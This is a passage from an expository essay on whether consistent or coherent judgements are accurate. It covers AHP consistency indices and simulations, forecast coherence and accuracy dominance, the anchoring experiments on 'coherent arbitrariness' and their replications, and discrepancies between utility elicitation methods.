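| C to A | 100 | 10 | 100 | 41.6 |
| D to B | 100 | 10 | 100 | 41.6 |
| D to A | 1,000 | 31.6 | 30 | 173 |
| Total squared error (in logarithms) | 0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Nora passes every check because if two ratios multiply to give a third, so do their square roots. Her values are 1, 3.16, 10 and 31.6, which are in the right order and have ratios that multiply correctly, but she understates D's value relative to A by a factor of 31.6. Cube roots or squares would also pass, as would answering 1 to every question, which makes all four items equal.

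Omar fails the consistency check. His answers imply that D is worth 1,000 times A, whether by way of B (10 × 100) or C (100 × 10), but his direct answer is 30. To repair his table, we take the geometric mean of each row. D's ratios to A, B, C and itself are 30, 100, 10 and 1, with a geometric mean of about 13.2. A's ratios to D, C, B and itself are 1/30, 1/100, 1/10 and 1, with a geometric mean of about 0.076. Dividing D's mean by A's makes D worth about 173 times A.

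The repair halves Omar's total squared error, as the theory predicts for a single wrong answer among four items. It also makes four of his five correct answers wrong. For instance, he correctly valued B at ten times A, and the repair changes this to 4.16 times. Even so, the repair widens Omar's lead over Nora in accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues also consider a repair that minimises the sum of absolute changes instead of squared changes, which makes it less sensitive to a few large errors. In Omar's case it would keep the five correct answers and change the 30 to 1,000. No consistency repair can help Nora, because her answers are already consistent. To correct them, a researcher would need outside evidence of how strongly she compresses ratios.

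A test for preference cycles would pass both of them, since Omar also has the items in the right order.

### Errors that belong to items

A consistency check cannot detect Nora's errors, or any others that leave each item with a single value across all comparisons. If a researcher thinks a famous paper is ten times as valuable as it really is, she will overstate it tenfold in every comparison, and the factors of ten will cancel around every loop. The check also misses the error when someone interprets "value" differently from the researcher, provided she does so in every answer.

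A consistency check can partly detect other systematic errors. Suppose a third respondent doubles every ratio of a larger item to a smaller one, so that neighbouring items in the example differ by a factor of 20 and D is worth 2,000 times A. Her table fails the check because 20 × 20 is 400, but her ratio for items two steps apart is 200. Only a sixth of the squared error is detectable, however. Repair lowers the ratios between neighbours from 20 to about 14, closer to the true value of 10, but raises the ratio of D to A from 2,000 to about 2,830, further from the true value of 1,000. The guarantee covers the total squared error in logarithms, not individual ratios. Here the total squared error would rise if we measured it in the ratios themselves.

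Thomas Saaty devised the consistency ratio, which measures how inconsistent a table of ratios is, but he also warned against treating consistency as accuracy. In *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty and Tran (2007) consider four items worth 12, 6, 1.33 and 1, which respondents have to compare on a scale that stops at 9. One table of comparisons is consistent because it sets the last two items equal. It gives each of them 6.5 per cent of the total value, although their true shares are 6.6 and 4.9 per cent. A second table is inconsistent but recovers all four shares almost exactly.

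The judgements in the inconsistent table are less accurate overall, with more than twice the consistent table's total squared error in logarithms. They include a 3 where the true ratio is 2 and an 8 where it is 12. But about 99 per cent of this error is detectable, so combining the judgements into values removes almost all of it. The consistent table's error is all undetectable and remains in the values. Saaty and Tran conclude, "Validity is the goal in decision-making, not consistency". They chose the numbers to make this point, so the example shows that a consistent table can give less accurate values, but not how often this happens.

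Answers based on a random ordering can also pass a consistency check. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, a study of language models that rank people for housing and emergency care, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) imagine a method that shuffles the items at random and then answers every question according to the shuffled order. It produces no circular triads, which are sets of three items whose preferences form a loop, yet its answers contain no information about the items. Running the method again would expose it because the order would change, but repetition wouldn't expose Nora, who would give the same answers each time. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way".

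### Accuracy dominance

A theorem about scoring probability forecasts gives a similar guarantee. One such score, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti gave two definitions of coherence. One rules out Dutch books, and the other requires that no rival set of forecasts has a lower Brier score in every possible outcome. The two definitions are equivalent.

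In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce developed the second idea into a defence of the probability axioms. According to Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes such arguments from Dutch-book arguments, which appeal to the results of acting on beliefs rather than to the value of the beliefs themselves.

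*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves the result for a class of scoring rules under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. It also proves the converse, that no rival forecast beats a coherent one in every case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later theorems for rules that don't simply add up a score for each event.

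The desert forecasters of the previous section show that the guarantee can be of little use. The nearest coherent forecast to the neighbour's 2 per cent for rain and 99 per cent for no rain is 1.5 and 98.5 per cent, which improves his Brier score by only 0.00005 whether or not it rains. The woman who gives rain a 90 per cent chance every day is already coherent, so no other forecast scores better than hers both when it rains and when it doesn't. A forecast of 1 per cent does much better on the 99 dry days in a hundred, but worse on the wet one. Over the hundred days her average score is about 1.60, much worse than the roughly 0.02 for the neighbour's uncorrected forecast.

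The theorem shows that for each incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast beats it, but not every coherent forecast does. If the neighbour became coherent by adopting the woman's numbers, he would do far worse. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast is safe for the same geometrical reason as least-squares repair. The correct answers (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't) are coherent whatever the weather, so the move brings him closer to the truth in either case, but it doesn't remove any error he shares with a coherent forecaster.

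Babic separates coherence from accuracy for a different reason. In his example, Alice weighs all her evidence properly and forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain on a November day in Seattle. If the day is dry, her forecast is inaccurate, but Babic attributes this to bad luck and doesn't count it against her rationality. On his view, coherence is part of judging how well someone used the information she had, while accuracy depends on what happened.

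Applying the guarantee to utilities also requires assuming that the target utility is coherent. Unlike the truth about the weather, it may not be. For example, repairing the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences would make predictions of her orders worse.

### Tables that cannot be inconsistent

Some methods prevent inconsistency or push respondents towards consistency as they answer. Temesi (2006), in *Consistency of the decision-maker in pair-wise comparisons*, gives an example of the second. A respondent says that one item is worth 2 times a second and 7 times a third, and that the second is worth 9 times the third. The interviewer points out that changing the 9 to 3.5 would make her answers consistent. In one version of the conversation, she keeps the 9 and changes the 2 to 1. In another, she lowers the 9 to 6 and the 2 to 1.5. In both versions, the interviewer replaces her 7 with a 9 calculated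 from the other two ratios, without asking her.

Both final tables are perfectly consistent, but the first item is worth the same as the second in one table and 1.5 times as much in the other. Temesi thinks such conversations can help people learn what their preferences are, and perhaps they do. But consistency can't show that a table is right, because the procedure would have produced a consistent table either way. Temesi also expects experts to be consistent or nearly so, and Nora would meet that standard.

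Asking fewer questions also makes errors harder to detect. A consistent table for n items has n−1 free values, so n−1 answers that link all the items are just enough to determine it, and none of them can contradict the others. In the formula for random errors, the detectable share is zero when m, the number of answers, equals n−1.

García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira (2025) propose a method of this type in *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making*. The respondent compares items in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round, as in a sports tournament. She shows how much she prefers each winner by placing blank cards between it and the loser, and the difference between them is the number of cards plus one. The cards measure differences, so the consistency rule is already additive, but the method can also use ratios.

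One test of the method used a colleague's four favourite films. She preferred *Back to the Future* to *The Matrix* by 2 units, *The Batman* to *Rocky* by 1, and *Back to the Future* to *The Batman* by 4. These differences determine the other three. *Back to the Future* beats *Rocky* by 4 + 1 = 5, *The Matrix* beats *The Batman* by 4 − 2 = 2, and *The Matrix* beats *Rocky* by 2 + 1 = 3. On a scale from 0 for *Rocky* to 1 for *Back to the Future*, *The Matrix* scores 0.6 and *The Batman* 0.2.

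García-Zamora and colleagues prove that the resulting table is always consistent, which they present as an advantage. But the proof holds for any answers. If the colleague had mistakenly entered 14 instead of 4 in the final, *The Matrix* would have scored 0.87 and *The Batman* 0.07, and the table would still have been consistent.

The missing questions also make the values less precise. If every answer contains an independent error with variance σ², comparing all six pairs and repairing the table leaves each difference with a variance of σ²/2. In the tournament, the difference between *The Matrix* and *Rocky* depends on three answers, so its variance is 3σ², six times as large. This assumes people answer six questions as carefully as three. García-Zamora and colleagues argue that long questionnaires tire people and lead to mistakes. This is a serious concern with 15 items, where comparing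 every pair takes 105 questions instead of 14.

Their web tool also lets users see and change the final ranking, so a user may notice that a calculated difference looks wrong. A researcher could test the table more directly by asking the colleague to compare *The Matrix* with *Rocky*. The table predicts a difference of 3 units, and her answer would be the first that could contradict the table.

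## Simulations in which the true values are known

Algebra can show which errors a consistency check misses, but not how large they are in a typical table of answers. Researchers study this by choosing true values, adding errors to the ratios between them, and testing whether the more consistent tables give better estimates of those values. Most of these simulations concern the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Saaty introduced in 1977 as a method of making decisions from ratio judgements.

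### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Someone choosing between job offers might first compare her criteria in pairs, such as pay against location, and then compare the offers in pairs under each criterion. She answers on a scale that runs from 1 (equal importance) through 3 (weak), 5 (strong) and 7 (very strong) to 9 (extreme), or with their reciprocals. The method turns each set of comparisons into weights that add up to 1. An offer's final score is the average of its weights under all the criteria, with more important criteria counting for more.

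*On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada, 2020) gives an example with four items. Each entry is the ratio of the item on the left to the item at the top.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 |

The geometric means of the rows give weights of 0.294, 0.468, 0.175 and 0.062. Saaty used a different estimate, which is still the most popular according to *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026). Multiplying the ratio of A to B by B's weight gives an estimate of A's weight, so A's row contains four estimates of it, one for each column. In a consistent table all four agree, and they add up to exactly four times A's weight. In an inconsistent table they disagree, but one set of weights still makes every row's total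 the same multiple of that row's weight. If M is the table and w the list of weights, then

Mw = λmax · w.

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, and the multiple λmax is its principal eigenvalue. Here the weights are 0.282, 0.474, 0.179 and 0.065, close to the geometric means. Kułakowski and colleagues prove that the eigenvector and geometric-mean estimates converge as inconsistency falls.

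For n items, λmax equals n if the table is consistent and exceeds n otherwise. Saaty's index of inconsistency is (λmax − n)/(n − 1). In the example, λmax is about 4.26, so the index is about 0.085. The consistency ratio divides this by the average index of random tables of the same size, which is about 0.9 for four items. The result is just under the usual limit of 0.10, so the table passes. Yet multiplying the ratios in the table makes B worth 10 times D through A and 20 times D through C, while the direct answer is 4.

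Saaty chose the limit so that an acceptable table would be at most a tenth as inconsistent as a random one. The limit therefore doesn't test whether the answers are correct. Even so, *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (Rutka and Smarzewski, 2026) calls insufficiently consistent tables "meaningless and unreliable" and recommends that experts repair them or leave them out. In language model evaluation, *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses the ratio to decide when to stop revising the weights of grading criteria.

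### An extra mistake that halves the error

In *New results on inconsistency indices*, Grzybowski (2015) objects that most researchers assume a lower inconsistency index means better weights. In one of his two counterexamples, the true weights are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The respondent knows every ratio exactly but has to round it to Saaty's scale. She rounds 7/6 and 4/3 to 1, and the other four ratios, which lie between 1.5 and 2.33, to 2. Her table is perfectly consistent, but it gives weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are off by 10.9 per cent on average.

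One of the ratios she rounds up, 0.30 to 0.20, is 1.5, which is equally close to 1 and 2. If she had rounded it down, her table would have been inconsistent, but the geometric-mean weights would have been off by only 5.5 per cent.

In Grzybowski's other example, the true weights are 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10. Two of the respondent's answers are wrong, even allowing for rounding. She says the first item is worth 3 times the second instead of 2, and the third is worth 4 times the fourth instead of 2. Grzybowski then adds another mistake by changing the ratio of the second item to the third from 1 to 2.

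| | True weight | Two wrong answers | Three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.46 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Second item | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.243 |
| Third item | 0.19 | 0.243 | 0.205 |
| Fourth item | 0.10 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Average relative error | | 19.2% | 10.2% |
| Saaty's index | | 0.017 | 0.058 |

These are geometric-mean weights, and the eigenvector method gives almost the same errors. The first two mistakes make the second item's weight too low and the third's too high, which reverses their order. The extra mistake favours the second item over the third, so it offsets much of that error and restores the correct order. It is also inconsistent with more of the other answers, so the index more than triples. Both tables would still fall within the 0.10 limit.

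### How often the index misleads

Grzybowski built these examples to illustrate a point, and he says that what matters is how likely such cases are. He therefore ran three simulations, which produced very different results.

In one, he generated random weights, chose a single ratio and made it more and more wrong in 25 steps. Saaty's index and the error of the weights rose together in every run, giving a rank correlation of 1. (A rank correlation measures how reliably two quantities rise together, and is zero if they show no such tendency.)

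In another simulation, he multiplied one ratio after another by the same factor, chosen at random between 1.1 and 1.8, until all of them were wrong. The rank correlation between Saaty's index and the absolute error of the eigenvector weights averaged only 0.23 for four items and 0.54 for seven.

The geometry in the previous section explains the difference. Enlarging a single error lengthens the arrow from the true ratios to the answers without turning it, so its detectable and undetectable parts grow in proportion. In the other simulation, each new error turns the arrow. By the end, the simulated respondent overrates whichever item comes first in each pair, so her mistakes are largely consistent with one another. For four items, the average squared error divides as follows, in units of the squared logarithm of the factor.

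| Wrong answers, out of 6 | Detectable part | Undetectable part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 3.83 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

After the fourth wrong answer, the table becomes more consistent on average while its weights keep getting worse.

Grzybowski's most realistic simulation mixed errors of different sizes in 240,000 tables of four items. He multiplied the ratios by small error factors, mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. In three quarters of the tables, he also multiplied one ratio by a factor between 2 and 4. He rounded all the answers to a scale. The weights were off by 0.018 on average in tables where Saaty's index was below about 0.005. The average error rose to 0.042 in tables with an index near 0.08, then fell to 0.039 in those above 0.15.

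For four items, the customary limit corresponds to an index of about 0.09. Below that limit, more consistent tables were more accurate. Above it, a higher index no longer meant a larger absolute error, so discarding a table with an index of 0.3 and keeping one with 0.08 would not improve absolute accuracy on average. Relative errors, by contrast, rose with the index over almost its whole range. Still, the index was a weak guide to the accuracy of any single table. A tenth of the most consistent group had errors above 0.035, and a tenth of the least consistent group had errors below 0.017.

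Whether such errors matter depends on the decision. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) points out that the order of two similar items can be uncertain even when the table is within the limit, and that a table far above the limit can still be good enough to order two very different items.

### Better indices and stricter limits

Saaty's index itself is part of the problem. Grzybowski proposed averaging the inconsistency of every set of three items instead. This raised the correlation in the equal-error simulation from 0.23 to 0.36 for four items and from 0.54 to 0.61 for seven. In the mixed simulation, the average error rose steadily with Grzybowski's index.

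Kazibudzki (2017), in *The quality of priority ratios estimation*, also gives an example in which inconsistent ratios produce more accurate weights than perfectly consistent ones. The true weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. Rounding the ratios gives a perfectly consistent table in which the first three items tie, with an average error of 0.036 and a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true order. He then rounds the ratio for each pair in each direction separately. The ratio of the first item to the second is 1.4, which rounds to 1, but the ratio of the second to the first is about 0.71, which rounds to 1/2. These rounded ratios contradict each other, yet they recover the true order and halve the average error to 0.018.

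He also simulated 10,000 tables of four items with errors much like Grzybowski's and found that several common indices did not rise steadily with the error, though an index of his own did. The average error rose from 0.025 in the group of tables that scored lowest on his index to 0.071 in the group that scored highest. This is good evidence that consistency can indicate something about accuracy when errors are mostly independent, although he tested the new index on the kind of errors that had exposed the weaknesses of the old ones.

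No consistency index can rank tables that are all perfectly consistent. In *The uncertainty related to the inexactitude of prioritization* (2023), Kazibudzki added errors to tables in 900,000 trials and kept only the 10,000 or so tables that were still consistent or nearly so. On Saaty's scale, their weights were off by an average of 0.054 for three items, 0.013 for four and 0.009 for nine. Half of the three-item tables had errors of no more than 0.014, but the worst tenth had errors of at least 0.23, which is very large for weights that average a third. A three-item table allows only one consistency check, which an inaccurate table can easily pass by luck.

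Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024), in *Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates*, tried to set a consistency threshold that would guarantee a chosen accuracy. They argue that existing thresholds are not based on how reliable the results need to be. Starting from five known weights between 1 and 9, they changed every ratio by up to a given percentage and searched for the changes that caused the largest errors in the weights. They searched separately for the changes that made the table of ratios least consistent, then paired the two results. On their index, where 1 means perfect consistency, the minimum is 0.94 for a user who will tolerate a 10 per cent error in the weights and 0.76 for one who will tolerate 50 per cent.

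These limits support a narrower conclusion than Tsyganok and colleagues draw. If errors of up to 20 per cent can never push the index below some value, then a table below that value must contain a larger error, but a table above it may contain one too. The guarantee holds only if the user already knows that no error exceeds 20 per cent, in which case every table passes and the check adds no information.

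### Agents who distrust incoherent evidence

People can also use coherence to filter new information. In 2011, physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light because it contradicted relativity, and it turned out that a faulty cable had caused the error. But physicists also spent decades discounting good measurements of the electron's charge because they disagreed with Robert Millikan's, which was slightly wrong. Trpin and Justin use these cases in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* to introduce a simulation of when such filtering helps.

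Their agents learn the probabilities in a model world with four variables: whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The agents know which variables affect which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds they receive 100 observations. Ordinary agents always update their probabilities. Filtering agents first work out which state of the world they would consider most likely after the update, and reject the update if that state is less coherent than the one they currently consider most likely.

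Coherence here means how strongly beliefs support one another, as "it is raining" supports "the grass is wet". One of Trpin and Justin's three measures divides the probability that all the statements are true by what that probability would be if the statements were independent. Both types of agent obey the probability axioms throughout, so neither would accept a Dutch book.

In the simulations with noisy evidence, a random share of the observed values was wrong. The filter helped most when 30 per cent were wrong and the agents' initial probabilities were within 0.05 of the truth. Filtering agents then finished 0.59 closer to the true probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. When 5 per cent were wrong and the initial probabilities could be off by up to 0.4, they finished 0.08 further away.

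Trpin and Justin simulated biased evidence by drawing some observations from an altered world, as if a sprinkler manufacturer were understating how often rain wets the grass. The filter did not help in any of the 48 combinations of bias and initial accuracy. The losses were at most 0.14, and negligible for agents who started close to the truth, but in a larger model with eight variables they reached 0.51. In one run, the filtering agent moved away from the truth while an agent without the filter moved towards it.

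Trpin and Justin attribute the filter's successes to its conservatism. An agent who starts near the truth and receives very noisy evidence benefits from ignoring much of it, whatever the reason for ignoring it. Comparing the filter with agents who reject the same number of updates at random would show how much of the benefit comes from coherence. An interviewer who questions every answer that clashes with earlier ones uses a similar filter, which keeps later slips from replacing good early answers but also makes early mistakes harder to correct.

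### The choice of errors

In all these simulations the researchers chose the errors, and that choice largely determined the result. Grzybowski obtained correlations of 1 and 0.23 from the same index by changing how he corrupted the tables.

To simulate random errors, he and Kazibudzki usually multiply each ratio by a factor that averages 1. Kazibudzki defends this by arguing that people's judgements, though inaccurate, aim at the truth. But someone like Nora may also be aiming at the truth, and in a simulation of such respondents every table would have an index of zero before rounding, however large the errors.

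Researchers must also judge how large the simulated errors should be. Kazibudzki criticises the common practice of drawing error factors between 0.01 and 1.99, which can at most double a ratio but can divide it by 100. A 9 could become 0.09, which rounds to 1/9 and turns an extreme preference into its opposite. He prefers a distribution from about 0.17 to 5.6, which he considers more realistic. Tsyganok and colleagues cap errors at 50 per cent because they think this largely matches the errors real experts make.

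Researchers also tend to keep the size of the errors fixed as they add items. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) warns that people become less precise as they compare more alternatives, so large tables from real experts are probably less consistent than simulated ones. If so, the higher correlations that Grzybowski found for seven items may be too optimistic. Deciding between these assumptions requires data on how people actually err. Experiments such as Linares's, which removed inconsistencies from real people's answers, use real errors instead of simulated ones.

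## Experiments in which people gave orderly but unreliable valuations

Experimenters can't measure the errors in a real person's answers as directly as in a simulation, because they don't know the person's true values. They still know that some answers are wrong if a random number shown before the questions changes people's valuations, or if two methods that should give the same utilities give different ones. In both kinds of experiment, people have given answers orderly enough to pass most coherence tests.

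### Prices from social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for it.

The offers were real, though no student could buy more than one product. A random device determined which of a student's two answers would count. If it was the second, the experimenters drew a random price, and the student bought the product at that price if it was no higher than her stated maximum. Stating her true maximum was therefore her best strategy, since overstating it could make her pay more than the product was worth to her, and understating it could make her miss a price she would have accepted.

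The digits carry no information about the products, but students with higher numbers offered much more.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
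| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Their relative valuations were much steadier. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The students with the lowest numbers offered 1.36 times as much for the rare wine as for the average one, and those with the highest numbers offered 1.35 times as much.

Ariely and his co-authors call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Someone whose number ends in 25 could reasonably accept or refuse the average wine at $25. If she accepts, she has to value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. On this account, a person who remembers her earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even if her first choice was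 arbitrary. This fits Slovic's view that people construct preferences when asked.

### Paying people to listen to a noise

The students may not have known what a trackball was worth. To rule this out, the same team had 132 people at MIT, mostly students, price a noise they had just heard, a high-pitched 30-second scream. The experimenters asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another whether they would for 50 cents, and asked a third neither question. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times for each duration. A computer drew a price between 5 cents and $1, and anyone who had asked for less heard the noise and received the computer's price.

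The computer also enforced a kind of coherence. After naming each price, the person had to say whether she would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more, and was told to reconsider if her replies contradicted the price.

People in the 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average, and those in the 10-cent group for 39.8 cents. This gap did not close over the nine rounds. The 50-cent group listened to fewer noises (2.8 compared with 4.5) and earned less money ($1.53 compared with $2.16). Yet people in every group asked for more to hear longer noises, and the ratios between their prices for different durations did not differ significantly between groups.

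These answers would pass the transitivity and ratio tests in the earlier sections. Someone with a single price for each duration has no preference cycles for a money pump to exploit, and the ratios of her prices multiply correctly. A Dutch-book test doesn't apply because she hasn't stated any probabilities. If the anchor (the number in the first question) raises all her prices by half, the ratios between noises stay the same and only the amount of money she assigns to each noise changes. That wouldn't matter to a researcher who wants to know how much worse 60 seconds is than 10, but it would matter to a council deciding how much to spend on quieter roads.

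In a third experiment, the order of the questions affected the ratios too. Ninety students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into an amount such as $6.78, then said how much they would want to be paid to hear noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and those below it for $3.55. Students who started with the shortest noise asked for $3.78 for it and $7.15 for the longest, while those who started with the longest asked for $5.16 for it and $2.01 for the shortest. Prices rose with duration in both orders, but students asked for 1.9 times as much for the longest noise as for the shortest in the first order and 2.6 times as much in the second.

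Trading did not correct the prices either. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid for the chance to earn money by listening to noises, after considering a payment of either 10 cents or $1. Bids within a group tended to move closer together over time, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not converge. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. Everyone in a group had considered the same initial amount, so their growing agreement was not evidence that the price was right.

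Asking again with a new anchor would not necessarily reveal the problem either. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. For the last noise, the rising group asked for 45 cents and the falling group asked for 63 cents, even though the rising group had just considered 90 cents and the falling group 10.

The effect also occurs when no money is involved. In Berkeley, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink. Those whose first question mentioned three minutes would listen for up to 162 seconds. Both groups would listen longer to avoid a larger drink.

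Comparing different people's answers can show how much of this order comes from the questions. Ariely and his co-authors cite a study in which Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for small and large quantities of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference in price was 2.5 times as large when the same person valued both quantities as when different people valued each. Seeing both quantities apparently prompted people to give prices that were further apart, so one person's orderly answers may exaggerate how sensitive her valuations usually are to quantity.

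### How well the anchoring results have held up

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 25.2 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 19.6. This 29 per cent difference is about half the size of the original, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). It also almost disappeared when answers above $1 were not counted as 101 cents, as they had been in the original study.

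Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that this was not a failure to replicate. The Bologna results were so imprecise that they were compatible both with no effect and with a percentage effect much larger than the original. Nearly half of the valuations were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. The anchor's effect, relative to the effect of the noise's duration, was about as large as in the original. The bloggers also reported successful replications of the social-security-number experiment, one of which used real purchases.

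Their criticism is fair, but the Bologna results still give some reason to expect a smaller effect. The estimate was 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71, compared with about 0.94 in the original experiment. Maniadis and his co-authors themselves urge caution about conclusions from one small experiment. They could not compare the two results precisely because the data from the original noise experiment no longer exist.

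A larger study, *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), found no statistically significant anchoring. The experimenters gave each of 316 people in Amsterdam a bottle of wine and a ten-sided die. Each person rolled the die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell the wine for that amount, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. People whose rolled price was in the top half asked for €6.07 on average, and those in the bottom half asked for €5.79. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by an estimated 2 cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents.

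Ioannidis and his co-authors suggest two possible reasons. Wine is familiar, so people may already have known roughly what it was worth to them. People also rolled the dice themselves, which may have made it obvious that the number meant nothing. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the social-security-number experiment also included wine.

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies from 24 articles and found a moderate overall anchoring effect, smaller than in the early reports. Anchors had more influence when they weren't random and when the experiment took place outside a laboratory, and less when people were selling instead of buying. Financial incentives made no discernible difference.

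Independent replications are especially valuable here because journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely co-authored, though neither retraction concerns the valuation experiments. *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that one, a 2012 paper on dishonesty, was retracted over concerns about fabricated data, and that investigators found signs of data tampering in the other, a 2002 paper on procrastination. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the 2002 data and wrote that the surviving records could not settle the questions about them.

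The large effects in the original experiments may therefore be unusual, and they don't establish that people's valuations are generally arbitrary. But the argument about coherence only requires that anchors sometimes change valuations without making them disorderly. In Amsterdam, 51 of the 316 people contradicted themselves, for example by agreeing to sell at the dice price and then asking for more. Excluding them did not change the result. The Amsterdam answers were less coherent than those in the first noise experiment, where the computer challenged contradictions, yet they showed no sign of anchoring.

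### One person, two sets of utilities

Researchers can also look for errors by measuring the same person's utilities in two ways. The traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok came from a probability-equivalence question, in which the person is given a sure outcome and states what chance of a better one would be equally good. In a certainty-equivalence question, the person is given a gamble and states what sure outcome would be equally good.

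Suppose a man says that $40 for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 1, then $40 has a utility of 0.5. We then ask him what chance of $100 is as good as $40 for certain. Expected utility theory requires him to say 50 per cent. If he says 70 per cent, this second answer gives $40 a utility of 0.7.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, linked the two kinds of question in this way and found serious discrepancies in all four of their experiments. Probability equivalence gave systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalence. Random errors can bias the comparison, but not in a way that would explain their results.

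A researcher who used only one method could easily miss the problem. Each method needs only one answer per utility, so, as in the film tournament, there are no extra answers to check for consistency. If the man then gave higher utilities to $60 and $80, his list would look sensible. But $40 can't have a utility of both 0.5 and 0.7 on the same scale, so at least one method must be wrong. Pooling the answers from both methods would reveal the contradiction but wouldn't show which answer to trust.

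The choice of elicitation method can affect medical decisions. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which the utility of one health state varied from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method. If death is 0 and full health is 1, a treatment that restored patients from this state to full health for ten years would be worth 5.2 years of healthy life at a utility of 0.48, but only 2 years at 0.80.

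### Distorted probabilities and loss aversion

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, offers an explanation. According to the theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to larger ones. They also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 50 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.42, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

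These estimates can produce both of the man's answers. Suppose his true utility for $40 is 0.42. He will consider it as good as a 50 per cent chance of $100, because he gives that chance a weight of 0.42, and the researcher will record 0.5. In the probability-equivalence question, the $40 is fixed, so he may think of it as already his. The gamble then offers a gain of $60 and threatens a loss of $40. If w(p) is the weight he gives to a probability p (with slightly different weights for gains and losses), he will be indifferent when

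w(p) × (1 − 0.42) = 2.25 × w(1 − p) × 0.42.

The solution is p = 0.70, so the researcher will record 0.7. Both methods overstate his utility.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, used such estimates to correct people's answers, and the discrepancy between the two methods disappeared in their experiment. But people differ in how strongly they distort probabilities, so a correction based on typical values can be wrong for a particular person.

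### The trade-off method

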